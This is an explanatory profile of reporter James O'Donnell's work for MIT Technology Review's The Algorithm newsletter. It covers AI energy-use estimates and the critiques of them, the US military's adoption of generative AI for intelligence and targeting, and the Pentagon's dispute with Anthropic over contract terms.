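# James O'Donnell's reporting for The Algorithm on AI's energy use, the military and US policy

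## Who is James O'Donnell, and what is The Algorithm?

James O'Donnell is a senior reporter at MIT Technology Review, where he covers artificial intelligence (AI). In early 2025 he became the regular writer of The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter. His most prominent work since then is an estimate of how much energy AI uses, which he and his colleague Casey Crownhart made in 2025. It became a finalist for the 2026 National Magazine Award. He has also reported on the American military's use of AI and on AI policy under the second Trump administration.

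MIT Technology Review dates from 1899. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology owns the nonprofit company that publishes it. But the company calls itself independent in the masthead of the January/February 2026 issue, *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), and says the Institute does not always share the views the magazine publishes.

### The newsletter before 2025

The Algorithm goes back at least to January 2018, the date of its entry in a newsletter directory, InboxReads' *The Algorithm* (2018). Karen Hao wrote it in the years that followed, and she reported on the ethics and social impact of AI, according to her staff biography, MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*. The Webby Awards named hers one of the best newsletters online, in 2018 according to a profile, Goethe-Institut's *Karen Hao*, or in 2019 according to Roush (2022), *MIT Tech Review's Hao is leaving*. In December 2020, the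 newsletter went out on Fridays to paying subscribers only, with the tagline "Artificial intelligence, demystified," according to the sign-up page, MIT Technology Review's *Newsletter Preferences*.

Hao's last day at the magazine was 30 March 2022. Melissa Heikkilä, who had covered AI for Politico Europe, joined that May and took over the newsletter. Late that year the magazine launched five newsletters, one for each weekday, and gave each to a single reporter. The Algorithm came out on Mondays. Crownhart wrote The Spark, on climate and energy, for Wednesdays, and The Technocrat covered technology policy on Fridays. O'Donnell's work has since overlapped with both.

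The fullest account of the format comes from an entry that MIT Technology Review (2023) submitted to the Online Journalism Awards. The entry is promotional, but it makes the design clear. One specialist writes to the reader in a chatty voice, explains the week's biggest news on the beat, and occasionally breaks a story. The five newsletters together had almost 400,000 subscribers at the time.

Heikkilä then left to become AI correspondent at the Financial Times, as Talking Biz News reported. She started there on 27 January 2025, and O'Donnell became the regular writer around that time.

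### O'Donnell's career and beat

O'Donnell came to AI from business and economics reporting. His portfolio, *Senior reporter at MIT Technology Review*, lists an economics degree from Tufts University, time in the sustainable agriculture movement writing about the harms of agribusiness, and a 2022 master's degree from the Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism at the City University of New York. In his early reporting, he investigated for ProPublica how the trucking industry lobbied successfully for smaller payouts to crash victims. For Documented, an outlet that covers immigrants in New York, he used data to expose wage theft in the state's horse racing industry, and by his account reforms followed within a month.

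O'Donnell moved towards technology reporting as a fellow at FRONTLINE, the investigative documentary programme on the American public broadcaster PBS. He reported on Discord, a chat platform that left its communities to do much of their own policing. He examined how that policy, together with the company's emphasis on privacy, contributed to pockets of extremism, and what part that policy played in the 2023 leak of classified American intelligence. FRONTLINE worked on the story with The Washington Post, and the collaboration produced a front-page article and a documentary that was nominated for an Emmy in 2024.

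Live Forever Club's directory entry *James O'Donnell* lists him at MIT Technology Review by February 2024. If that date is right, he had probably been on the staff for about a year when he took over the newsletter. MIT Technology Review's *James O'Donnell*, a speaker biography for a 2025 event, gives his title as "AI Reporter". By the first issue of 2026, he was a senior reporter covering AI and hardware.

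That biography describes his beat as what happens when AI leaves the research lab, citing self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery and chatbots. The portfolio describes a narrower recent focus on "the ways AI meets policing, war, and surveillance," which better fits his work in 2025 and 2026. He reported that Securus, a company that runs phone services for prisons, was using generative AI to monitor the calls of inmates and immigration detainees. He also reported on a police-technology firm that offered departments a way to track people while skirting laws against facial recognition, a story that drew a response from the American Civil Liberties Union. In another story, he revealed that the Department of Homeland Security was using video generators from Google and Adobe to make content for the public. In 2026 he broke the news that the Pentagon planned to have AI companies train models on classified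 data.

What most of these have in common is a public institution adopting a company's product, and people on the receiving end who have little say in the matter. The trucking and horse racing stories were not so different. (There are exceptions, such as a long feature on companies that make AI music generators.)

O'Donnell's portfolio also includes claims about the impact of his work, such as that the energy investigation "sparked disclosures from major companies" and that prison rights groups cited the Securus story while drafting federal policy. These are his own claims, on a page meant to present his work well. They may be right, but the awards and nominations are easier to check.

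### Stories, columns and the Financial Times series

O'Donnell publishes reported stories and a newsletter column. The stories run on the magazine's website and include interviews, documents and replies from the organisations concerned. The column often follows within days, and in it he explains what he learned from the reporting or what he thinks of it. Subscribers receive the column first by email. The magazine then posts it on the website, where it looks much like any other article but carries a line saying it first appeared in The Algorithm.

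Two pieces from April 2025 show the pattern. *Generative AI Is Learning to Spy for the US Military* was a reported story about US Marines who had used generative AI on deployment. The column *Phase Two of Military AI Has Arrived* followed within the week and took up the larger questions the story had raised. The column also highlighted a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, according to CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), which dates the column to 15 April.

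A story and its column usually share the same reporting, so a fact that appears in both has not been independently confirmed. The story is the better place to look for the evidence, and the column for the interpretation.

A third form joined these two on 29 October 2025, when the magazine and the Financial Times announced The State of AI, a joint newsletter series to run on Mondays from 3 November. According to *FT and MIT Tech Review partner on AI newsletter* (Roush, 2025), correspondents from the two newsrooms would report and comment together on subjects ranging from the rivalry between the United States and China to the technology's environmental and ethical limits. The series was open to subscribers of either publication and to readers of The Algorithm. O'Donnell took part in an exchange about AI in war with Helen Warrell of the Financial Times. This kind of exchange belongs with the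 columns because it consists of two informed people arguing about where things are heading, with the reporting mostly in the background.

It is unclear whether O'Donnell still writes The Algorithm in late 2026. He wrote *Phase Two*, from April 2025. An independent archive of the magazine's articles, *MIT Technology Review* (2026), shows two editions from March 2026, one on how AI was turning the conflict with Iran into theatre and one on where OpenAI's technology might turn up in that war. Both cover his usual subjects and are probably his, but the archive lists no bylines.

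There are inconclusive signs that someone else wrote the newsletter after that. In September 2026 Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, wrote a column on AI company leaders who had begun calling for a slowdown, MIT Technology Review's *The AI Industry Has Taken a Doomer Turn* (2026). The file name of its illustration contains "AIAlgo," which suggests the column was an edition of The Algorithm. Even if it was, Heaven may have been filling in for a week. Heaven also wrote a column called The Algorithm in the January/February 2026 print issue, but that is weak evidence about who writes the email, because the print magazine borrows its newsletters' names for its columns and several people may write under the same name.

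### Generative AI, training and inference

People use the term "AI" loosely. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and points out that people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech or match photographs of the same face. The list is useful even to readers who don't share all of Bender's scepticism. For example, software that picks out a vehicle in drone footage and a chatbot that summarises an intelligence report both count as military AI, but they work and fail in different ways.

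Most of O'Donnell's reporting since 2025 concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, video or other content in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text. These models handle text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Image and video generators commonly start from random noise instead and clean it up over many steps until a picture emerges.

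The calculation depends on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that together determine the output for a given input. Training is how these numbers get good values. The weights start more or less random. A computer takes a passage of text, has the model predict each next token, measures how far off the predictions were and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Training a large model takes many specialised chips weeks or months.

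Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, and each new token in a reply requires another pass through the model. A long answer therefore uses more computation than a short one, and a model that writes out pages of reasoning before answering uses even more.

Training uses a large amount of energy before anyone can use the model, while inference uses a small amount with every request. If training takes energy *T* and an average request takes *e*, the total after *N* requests is *T* + *N* × *e*, and inference has used more energy than training once *N* is larger than *T* divided by *e*. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can pass that point, but a model that hardly anyone uses may never reach it.

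The distinction between training and inference also matters for privacy and secrecy. In the Securus story, the company trained its model on calls made by thousands of Texas inmates who had not consented, then ran the model on other people's calls. A soldier who pastes a classified document into a chatbot is using inference, which does not change the model's weights, although the operator may keep a copy of the document. If a company trains a model on the document, the weights can retain traces of it, and someone with access to the model may later be able to extract them.

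OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can send a request and read the reply but cannot see the computation in between. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models and measure the electricity they use.

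## How did O'Donnell and Crownhart estimate AI's energy use, and has the estimate held up?

In May 2025, after six months of work, O'Donnell and Crownhart published *We Did the Math on AI's Energy Footprint*, which sought to find out how much electricity a chatbot uses to answer one question. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not give them useful figures, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post, *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (2025). The two reporters used measurements of open-weight models instead. To estimate future energy use, they relied on a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds.

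The measurements have held up well for text but are less reliable for video. The projection of total data-centre demand is on course so far, but its best-remembered figure, that AI could use as much electricity as 22% of US households by 2028, comes from the top of a wide range.

### Measuring models that anyone can download

A device that draws one watt uses one joule every second, so in an hour it uses 3,600 joules, or one watt-hour (Wh). A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 watt-hours, and a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for the electricity used by a country's data centres, is a billion kilowatt-hours.

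The method starts with a researcher running an open-weight model on an H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI data centres use, giving it varied prompts and recording how much energy the chip uses per response. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, averaged 57 joules. O'Donnell and Crownhart doubled this to 114 joules to allow for cooling, the server's other processors and everything else the data centre has to power. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, used 3,353 joules at the chip, or 6,706 in total after doubling. They also doubled the figures for images, although nobody had worked out the chip's share of the energy for image generators. The experts they consulted expected the difference from text models to be small.

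| One response | Joules | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Llama 3.1 8B | 114 | 0.03 |
| Text, Llama 3.1 405B | 6,706 | 1.9 |
| Image, standard quality (Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) | 2,282 | 0.6 |
| Image, higher quality | 4,402 | 1.2 |
| Five-second video, older model, 8 frames per second | 109,000 | 30 |
| Five-second video, newer model, 16 frames per second | 3,400,000 | 944 |

Generating an image uses less energy than generating an answer with the largest text model. The higher-quality version of the image takes twice as many steps to remove the noise, so it uses about twice the energy.

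Generating a video uses far more energy than generating a text answer, but the ratio depends on which text answer is used for comparison. The newer video figure is about 500 times the figure for an answer from the large Llama model and about 30,000 times the figure for one from the small model. A multiple of 42,000 has also circulated, which implies a text answer of only about 81 joules, presumably to an easy question put to a small model. All of these ratios can be correct at once.

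The video figure is also the least reliable number in the table. It comes from one open-weight model, whose predecessor, only three months older, used about a thirtieth as much energy. The Wall Street Journal later ran its own test. *WSJ's new AI experiment*, a newsletter summary from AI Exec, gives a total of 110,000 Wh for 1,000 clips, or 110 Wh per clip, about an eighth of the newer model's figure. The clips may have differed in length and quality, so this doesn't refute the higher number, but it is a good reason not to apply that figure to AI video in general.

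### The charity runner's 2.9 kilowatt-hours

To make the numbers concrete, O'Donnell and Crownhart imagined someone who is running a marathon for charity. The runner asks a model 15 questions about fundraising, makes 10 attempts at an image for a flyer and makes three attempts at a five-second video for Instagram. They put the day's total at about 2.9 kWh, enough to run a microwave for more than three and a half hours. With the larger Llama and the higher-quality images, the sum goes like this:

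- 15 questions × 6,706 joules = 100,590 joules, or 28 Wh
- 10 images × 4,402 joules = 44,020 joules, or 12 Wh
- 3 videos × 3,400,000 joules = 10,200,000 joules, or 2,833 Wh

The videos account for about 98% of the 2.9 kWh. Without them, the day's total is 40 Wh, or roughly three minutes of microwaving. With the small Llama model, the 15 questions would use half a watt-hour in total.

The best-known criticism of the investigation concerns this example. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Andy Masley welcomed and accepted the new measurements, which agreed with his earlier estimates for text, but called the example drastically misleading. He compared it to expressing shock at the total price of a pack of gum, an energy drink and a seven-course restaurant meal without saying which item was responsible. He meets many people who already feel guilty about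 using chatbots, and he feared they would believe that a day of ordinary AI use takes as much energy as running a microwave for hours. One added sentence about the videos would have prevented this misunderstanding.

Masley is right about the example, but it is less clear that he and the reporters disagree about anything else of substance. O'Donnell and Crownhart wrote that they didn't want to scold individuals, and further down they pointed out that average users aren't responsible for most of the demand, though a reader is more likely to remember the marathon runner than a qualification several screens later. In The Algorithm in September 2025, O'Donnell called the energy for a chatbot answer undoubtedly small and wrote that researchers in the field don't suggest any one person's use is a significant burden on the climate.

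A second dispute concerns how much outsiders can know. O'Donnell and Crownhart quoted Boris Gamazaychikov, head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce, who thought that without disclosure "we have little to go on at all." Masley replied with an upper bound. He assumed that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft have the equivalent of 800,000 H100 chips, each drawing its full 700 watts around the clock, and use them only for ChatGPT. The chips would then use 13.4 million kWh a day, or 13.4 Wh per prompt if spread over a billion prompts, not counting cooling.

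The bound rules out the wilder guesses, but it is seven times the figure for the large Llama, so it doesn't narrow things down much. Masley's other argument, which is more useful, is that the large Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, while OpenAI's GPT-4o probably used only a fraction of its own, so a ChatGPT answer probably took less energy than one from the large Llama. O'Donnell and Crownhart had declined to make that inference and warned readers not to treat the Llama figures as a stand-in for ChatGPT.

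### What the companies disclosed

AI companies published some of the missing numbers within three months. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post excerpted by Willison that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. In August Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 Wh. In between, the French company Mistral published an estimate of emissions instead of energy.

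Altman's figure is about 1,220 joules and Google's is about 860. Both fall between the small Llama and the large one, and O'Donnell noted that they were close to what he and Crownhart had estimated for medium-sized models. *Power Hungry*, the magazine's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, goes further and claims that the companies' numbers "validated" the investigation. That is a bit generous, because the large Llama's answer takes 59 times as much energy as the small one's, and almost any plausible disclosure would have fallen between them. The company figures do confirm the order of magnitude, which is useful because an estimate of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT query had been widely used, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

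Epoch AI, a research group, had already published a more precise estimate in February 2025 of 0.3 Wh per ChatGPT query, which O'Donnell and Crownhart cited. Epoch AI assumed that the model uses 100 billion weights per token and performs two arithmetic operations for each weight, or 200 billion operations per token. It also assumed a fairly long answer of 500 tokens, which takes 100 trillion operations, and calculated the energy from the chip's speed and power. Experts told O'Donnell and Crownhart that the true number was, if anything, higher. Altman later gave a slightly higher figure, and Google gave a slightly lower one.

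Google's disclosure also allows a check on the doubling. Its AI chips used 58% of the 0.24 Wh, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines on standby and the building. Multiplying the chips' energy by about 1.7 would have given Google's total, so doubling was a decent rule of thumb, though perhaps a little high.

O'Donnell returned to the subject in the September column, *Three Big Things We Still Don't Know About AI's Energy Burden*. Altman had not explained which model he meant, how OpenAI measured the energy or how much it varies. Google's number is a median, so it doesn't show how much energy the heaviest requests use. If 90 requests out of 100 use 0.24 Wh and the other ten use 10 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is about 1.2 Wh. Heavy requests include those that produce long answers or use models that reason at length before replying. Both figures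 cover only text chat, not images, video or the AI that companies build into other products.

They also leave out training, though this matters less for a popular chatbot. MIT Technology Review's investigation included an estimate that OpenAI used 50 gigawatt-hours (50 million kWh) to train GPT-4, about what San Francisco uses in three days. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per answer, ChatGPT would use the same amount after 147 billion answers, or about two months at the 2.5 billion prompts a day OpenAI was reporting in the summer of 2025. His figure may well describe a different model from GPT-4, but the result fits the investigation's estimate that inference takes 80 to 90% of AI's computing power.

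### From electricity to emissions

The emissions from a request also depend on where the electricity comes from. O'Donnell and Crownhart reported that data centres' electricity produces 48% more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than the US average. The figure comes from an inventory of 2,132 US data centres that operated between September 2023 and August 2024, which got 56% of their electricity from fossil fuels. In a later inventory of 403 of the largest centres, for May 2024 to April 2025, emissions were 545 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, again about 48% above the US average. Both inventories cover data centres in general, so the electricity used for any particular AI model could be much cleaner or dirtier.

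At 545 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, an answer from the large Llama model causes about one gram and the newer five-second video about half a kilogram. Masley had previously assumed 3 Wh per prompt at average American carbon intensity. He found that the lower energy figure and the higher carbon intensity almost exactly cancelled out, so he left his emissions estimate unchanged.

Mistral's disclosure is in the same range. Its figures, which Willison reproduced, put a 400-token answer from its assistant Le Chat at 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. Training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions, equivalent to 18 billion such answers. A reader can't convert the 1.14 grams to watt-hours without knowing what power Mistral uses and how much of the total comes from making the hardware, so the figure is only a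 loose check on the American numbers.

### The projection for 2028

Nobody could calculate a national total from these measurements, because nobody outside the companies knows how many requests of each kind there are. The Berkeley researchers instead estimate how many servers companies have bought and will buy, multiply by the average power each one draws, and add storage, networking and cooling. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) put the electricity use of US data centres at 176 TWh in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Berkeley Lab (2025) described this as a doubling or tripling.

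The claim that AI could use as much electricity as 22% of households comes from the AI part of that projection, which O'Donnell and Crownhart gave as 165 to 326 TWh in 2028. The 22% matches the upper figure, and the lower one would make it about 11%. Most people who repeat the 22% leave out the range.

"Forecasts are very uncertain," Smith (2025) told a conference a month after the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* came out. Smith explained that chip orders and buildings under construction can support a forecast for three or four years, but that anything longer is much more speculative. O'Donnell and Crownhart also reported the laboratory's complaint that companies disclose too little for reasonable projections, a passage that the data site FlowingData (2025) picked out when it recommended the article.

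The best test so far is the laboratory's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the earlier report's range. In its central case, their use grows 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, and reaches 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range. For 2030 it projects 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

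So the total has held up. The 22% looks somewhat early. In the new central case, AI servers take 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030. Even if they already had that share in 2028, they would use about 255 TWh, which is closer to 17% of households. By 2030 they would use about 357 TWh and pass the old upper figure. (This is a rough calculation, and the update's own uncertainty is large enough to move it a year or more either way.)

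Willison objected to the word "AI" itself. O'Donnell and Crownhart wrote that AI "began to change everything" in 2017, and that energy-intensive hardware led data centres to double their electricity use by 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of that growth came before the boom in generative AI. The update supports his objection. In 2018 almost all US servers were still conventional, and Smith and colleagues attribute the growth from 2018 to 2024 to both conventional and AI servers. Their definition of AI also includes speech recognition, visual perception and translation. The article made it easy to misread the 22% as a forecast for chatbots. Willison still agreed with the article's broad message that most individual prompts use very little energy but the total is substantial.

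At 2.5 billion prompts a day and 0.34 Wh each, ChatGPT's text answers would use about 0.3 TWh a year. US data centres used about 224 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency estimates reported by the science magazine Nautilus. ChatGPT's text answers would be equal to about 0.14% of that.

### Did the demand arrive?

The last of the three unknowns in O'Donnell's September column was whether people would use AI on the scale the companies were building for. He saw signs that they might not. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed users, a group at MIT had found that 95% of businesses were getting no return on their AI investments, and revenue was still hard to earn. If the demand failed to appear, he reasoned, the surge in electricity use might be short-lived.

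A year later those doubts look weaker. OpenAI estimated that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by March 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered that November. Revenue is no longer "elusive", though profit may still be. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, which it blamed mainly on the price of short-term computing contracts.

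Electricity use has kept rising as well. A United Nations University report put the world's data centres at 448 TWh in 2025 and expected their energy use to double within four years, according to Associated Press' *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026). But electricity is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because a server uses power while it waits for work. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as

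average power = operating power × *u* + idle power × (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the server's utilisation, its average workload as a share of the maximum. Companies have to install enough servers for the busiest hours, so for inference the researchers now assume that *u* reaches only 20% by 2030. Their 2024 report had assumed 40%. They set idle power at 20% of a server's maximum. On those assumptions, at least 44% of the electricity that an inference server uses goes on waiting.

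Nobody outside the industry has good data on either number. Some experts told the researchers that idle power could reach half the maximum in data centres that keep servers ready for quick replies. Raising both assumptions to 30% increases the 2030 projection by a fifth, more than any other single change the researchers tried.

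## What has he reported about the military's use of AI?

O'Donnell's defense reporting follows the American military's shift from using AI mainly to pick out objects in images, as it had since 2017, to also using large language models to read intelligence and, later, to help choose targets. In April 2025 his main sources were Marines who had tried the new tools and spoke under their own names. By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and his most important source was a defense official who spoke on background, so O'Donnell could use the information but not the official's name. MIT Technology Review collected six of the defense stories in an eBook that year.

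The later stories made more news but have weaker evidence behind them. The official mostly described what the Pentagon might do and would not confirm that it was doing so.

### Marines in the Pacific

For much of 2024, about 2,500 members of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit sailed around the Pacific on three ships. *Generative AI Is Learning to Spy for the US Military* described an experiment on board in which the Marines who watched for local threats used generative AI for the first time to get through thousands of unclassified foreign articles, reports, images and videos. Captain Kristin Enzenauer used it to translate and summarise foreign news. Captain Will Lowdon used it to help write daily and weekly reports for his commanders, and said the unit still had to validate the sources.

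Vannevar Labs, a company founded by veterans of US intelligence, built the tools. In November 2024 it won a production contract worth up to $99 million from the Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the Pentagon that buys from start-ups. Its software translates material, flags threats and assesses political sentiment, and users query it through a chatbot.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the sentiment analysis in particular. She argued that language models are too inaccurate for work that demands precision, and that even people struggle to judge how hostile a place is from media coverage alone. If the software misjudges the hostility, commanders may escalate needlessly or be unprepared for a real threat.

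The officers' accounts are good evidence that the unit used the tools and found them fast, but much weaker evidence that the summaries were accurate, because a busy analyst notices hours saved more easily than an article the model summarized incorrectly.

### Three questions about phase two

In the column that followed, *Phase Two of Military AI Has Arrived*, O'Donnell compared the military's adoption of AI to the public's. When phones learned to recognise friends in photographs, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used similar software on drone footage. When the public began using chatbots, the military did too. He then asked how useful a human check is, how AI affects secrecy, and how far up the chain of command its advice should go.

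Khlaaf told O'Donnell that the usual reassurance, a "human in the loop" who reviews the output before anyone acts on it, is not always a meaningful safeguard. If a model has drawn on thousands of documents to reach a conclusion, the reviewer can't read them all, and the model was supposed to spare people that work.

A less familiar problem is secrecy, because several harmless documents can together reveal a secret. For example, a port's delivery schedule, a supplier's contract and a sailor's public post might together show when a ship will leave. Intelligence agencies call this classification by compilation. Putting the pieces together used to take a patient analyst, but a language model can do it while answering an ordinary question. Chris Mouton, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, told O'Donnell that nobody had come up with great answers on how to classify what these systems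 produce. The Pentagon later launched a pilot programme to manage classification with AI, in October 2026, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The memo behind it attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures. Faster labelling may reduce the backlog, but it doesn't settle how to label a chatbot's synthesis of open sources.

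O'Donnell saw the tools moving up the chain of command, from routine analysis towards the decisions of senior commanders. A year later, nearly everything he wrote about the military concerned this shift.

### Half the testing office

In June 2025 O'Donnell wrote that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to about 45, a cut that had drawn little attention outside the defense press. Congress created the office in the 1980s to judge, independently of the armed services and their contractors, whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth presented the cut as a way to reduce bureaucracy and get weapons to troops faster. O'Donnell was concerned that the Pentagon was buying more AI just as it lost about half the people who check such purchases.

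This story holds up best, partly because it began with a public order. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found in 2026 that the reductions limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Staff had trouble getting test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and the loss of secure workspace hampered oversight involving classified information. Some staff also feared that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests.

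The loss probably matters more for generative AI than for the older kind. A tester can show an image classifier a thousand labelled photographs and count the mistakes, but no comparable answer key exists for a chatbot's advice about which of forty targets to strike first.

### The exchange with Helen Warrell

In November 2025, as part of the Financial Times series, O'Donnell discussed AI in war with Helen Warrell, an investigations reporter at the paper and its former defense and security editor. Warrell opened by imagining a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2027 that combines autonomous drones, AI-generated cyberattacks and a flood of disinformation. She contrasted that fear with the view of Keith Dear, a former British officer who runs an AI company, that existing law is sufficient. In his view, militaries should test a system, deploy it once they are confident in it, and hold the commander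 responsible for whatever it does.

O'Donnell was more interested in why the companies had changed their minds about military work. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules forbade the use of its models for warfare, but by the end of the year it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones. He attributed the change to hype about what AI could do in battle and to money, since models are expensive to build and the Pentagon has an enormous budget. This explanation is plausible, but he offered no inside account of OpenAI's decision. Within four months, a different company turned the Pentagon down, which was a test of his explanation.

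### Anthropic, OpenAI and "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates of what followed from a court opinion:

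- In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.
- On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

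On 28 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a 2 March column, *OpenAI's "Compromise" with the Pentagon Is What Anthropic Feared*, O'Donnell argued that the terms differed from those Anthropic had just failed to get, despite sounding similar. Anthropic had wanted the right to forbid certain uses even where they were legal, while the contract language OpenAI published mostly bound the Pentagon to existing laws and policies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, read the excerpt the same way.

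How much that protects depends on what the laws and policies forbid, and they forbid little when it comes to autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's directive doesn't ban weapons that find and fire on targets without human input. It requires senior officials to review whether such a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and broad human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may be enough to meet that standard. A promise to follow the directive is therefore much weaker than a promise not to build such weapons.

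O'Donnell acknowledged that, as a second safeguard, OpenAI kept control of the safety rules trained into its models, so a model could refuse a task that broke those rules even if the contract allowed it. He doubted this would be reliable, since companies have never enforced such rules perfectly and OpenAI had not explained how its rules for the military would differ from those for the public. Days later, OpenAI added explicit language against domestic surveillance of Americans, which answers part of the criticism and suggests that the critics had a point.

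Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By then the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). That was about a month after the original 180-day deadline.

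### A chatbot that ranks targets

The war with Iran began on 28 February, during this dispute. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the attack even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

In his 12 March story, *A Defense Official Reveals How AI Chatbots Could Be Used for Targeting Decisions*, O'Donnell reported that people might feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system that the Pentagon was fielding for classified work. They might then ask the system to prioritize the targets, taking into account factors such as the current locations of aircraft. People would check the results and recommendations before acting on them.

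The official offered this as an example of how things might work and would neither confirm nor deny that the military was working that way. Models from OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were candidates only in theory, because both companies' agreements were new. The official did say that generative AI was already reducing the time that targeting takes, but gave no details when asked how much time was saved once people had double-checked the output.

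Other outlets went further and reported, according to the Brennan Center's summary, that the Pentagon was already using AI to generate hundreds of recommended targets in Iran, locate and rank them, and assess whether striking them was legal, with Claude built into Maven. Those reports also relied largely on unnamed sources. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said on the record on 11 March that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. He wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" but did not describe a chatbot ranking targets.

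The most useful part of the story compares two technologies. Maven began with computer vision, software that scans footage and marks what looks like a vehicle or a building. Its successor, Maven Smart System, shows the results on a map, with possible targets in one colour and friendly forces in another. Someone who doubts a mark can look at the underlying image. Generative AI adds a conversational interface, whose answers are easier to get but harder to verify. A reviewer can check "this is a missile launcher" against one image, but checking "strike this one first" requires comparing that target with every other on the list and knowing where the aircraft are, which is most of the work the model was meant to save. Reviewers therefore have to check less thoroughly or give up much of the speed.

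On the war's first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The evidence linking the strike to AI is poor, though readers naturally connected it with O'Donnell's story, which appeared while the Pentagon was still investigating. According to a preliminary military assessment described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. The same account mentions an AI-generated target list and inadequate human supervision, but it calls AI's role unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. An out-of-date map would mislead a person or a model, but a faster process leaves less time for somebody to notice the error.

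Two editions of The Algorithm that month, both probably O'Donnell's, looked at other parts of the war. The 9 March edition covered dashboards that amateurs had built with AI, which combined satellite images, ship tracking, news feeds and betting markets. It argued that they gave viewers a feeling of being informed without much understanding. The 16 March edition considered where OpenAI's models might be used: in choosing targets, in the drone defenses the company was developing with Anduril, or in office work through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon did not announce that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the portal until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), so a signed agreement is poor evidence that a product is already in use.

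### Training on secrets

On 17 March O'Donnell reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. His source was again a defense official speaking on background, and two people familiar with such operations explained how they work. Claude was already answering questions about classified material, which does not change the model, but training on that material could leave traces of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in it.

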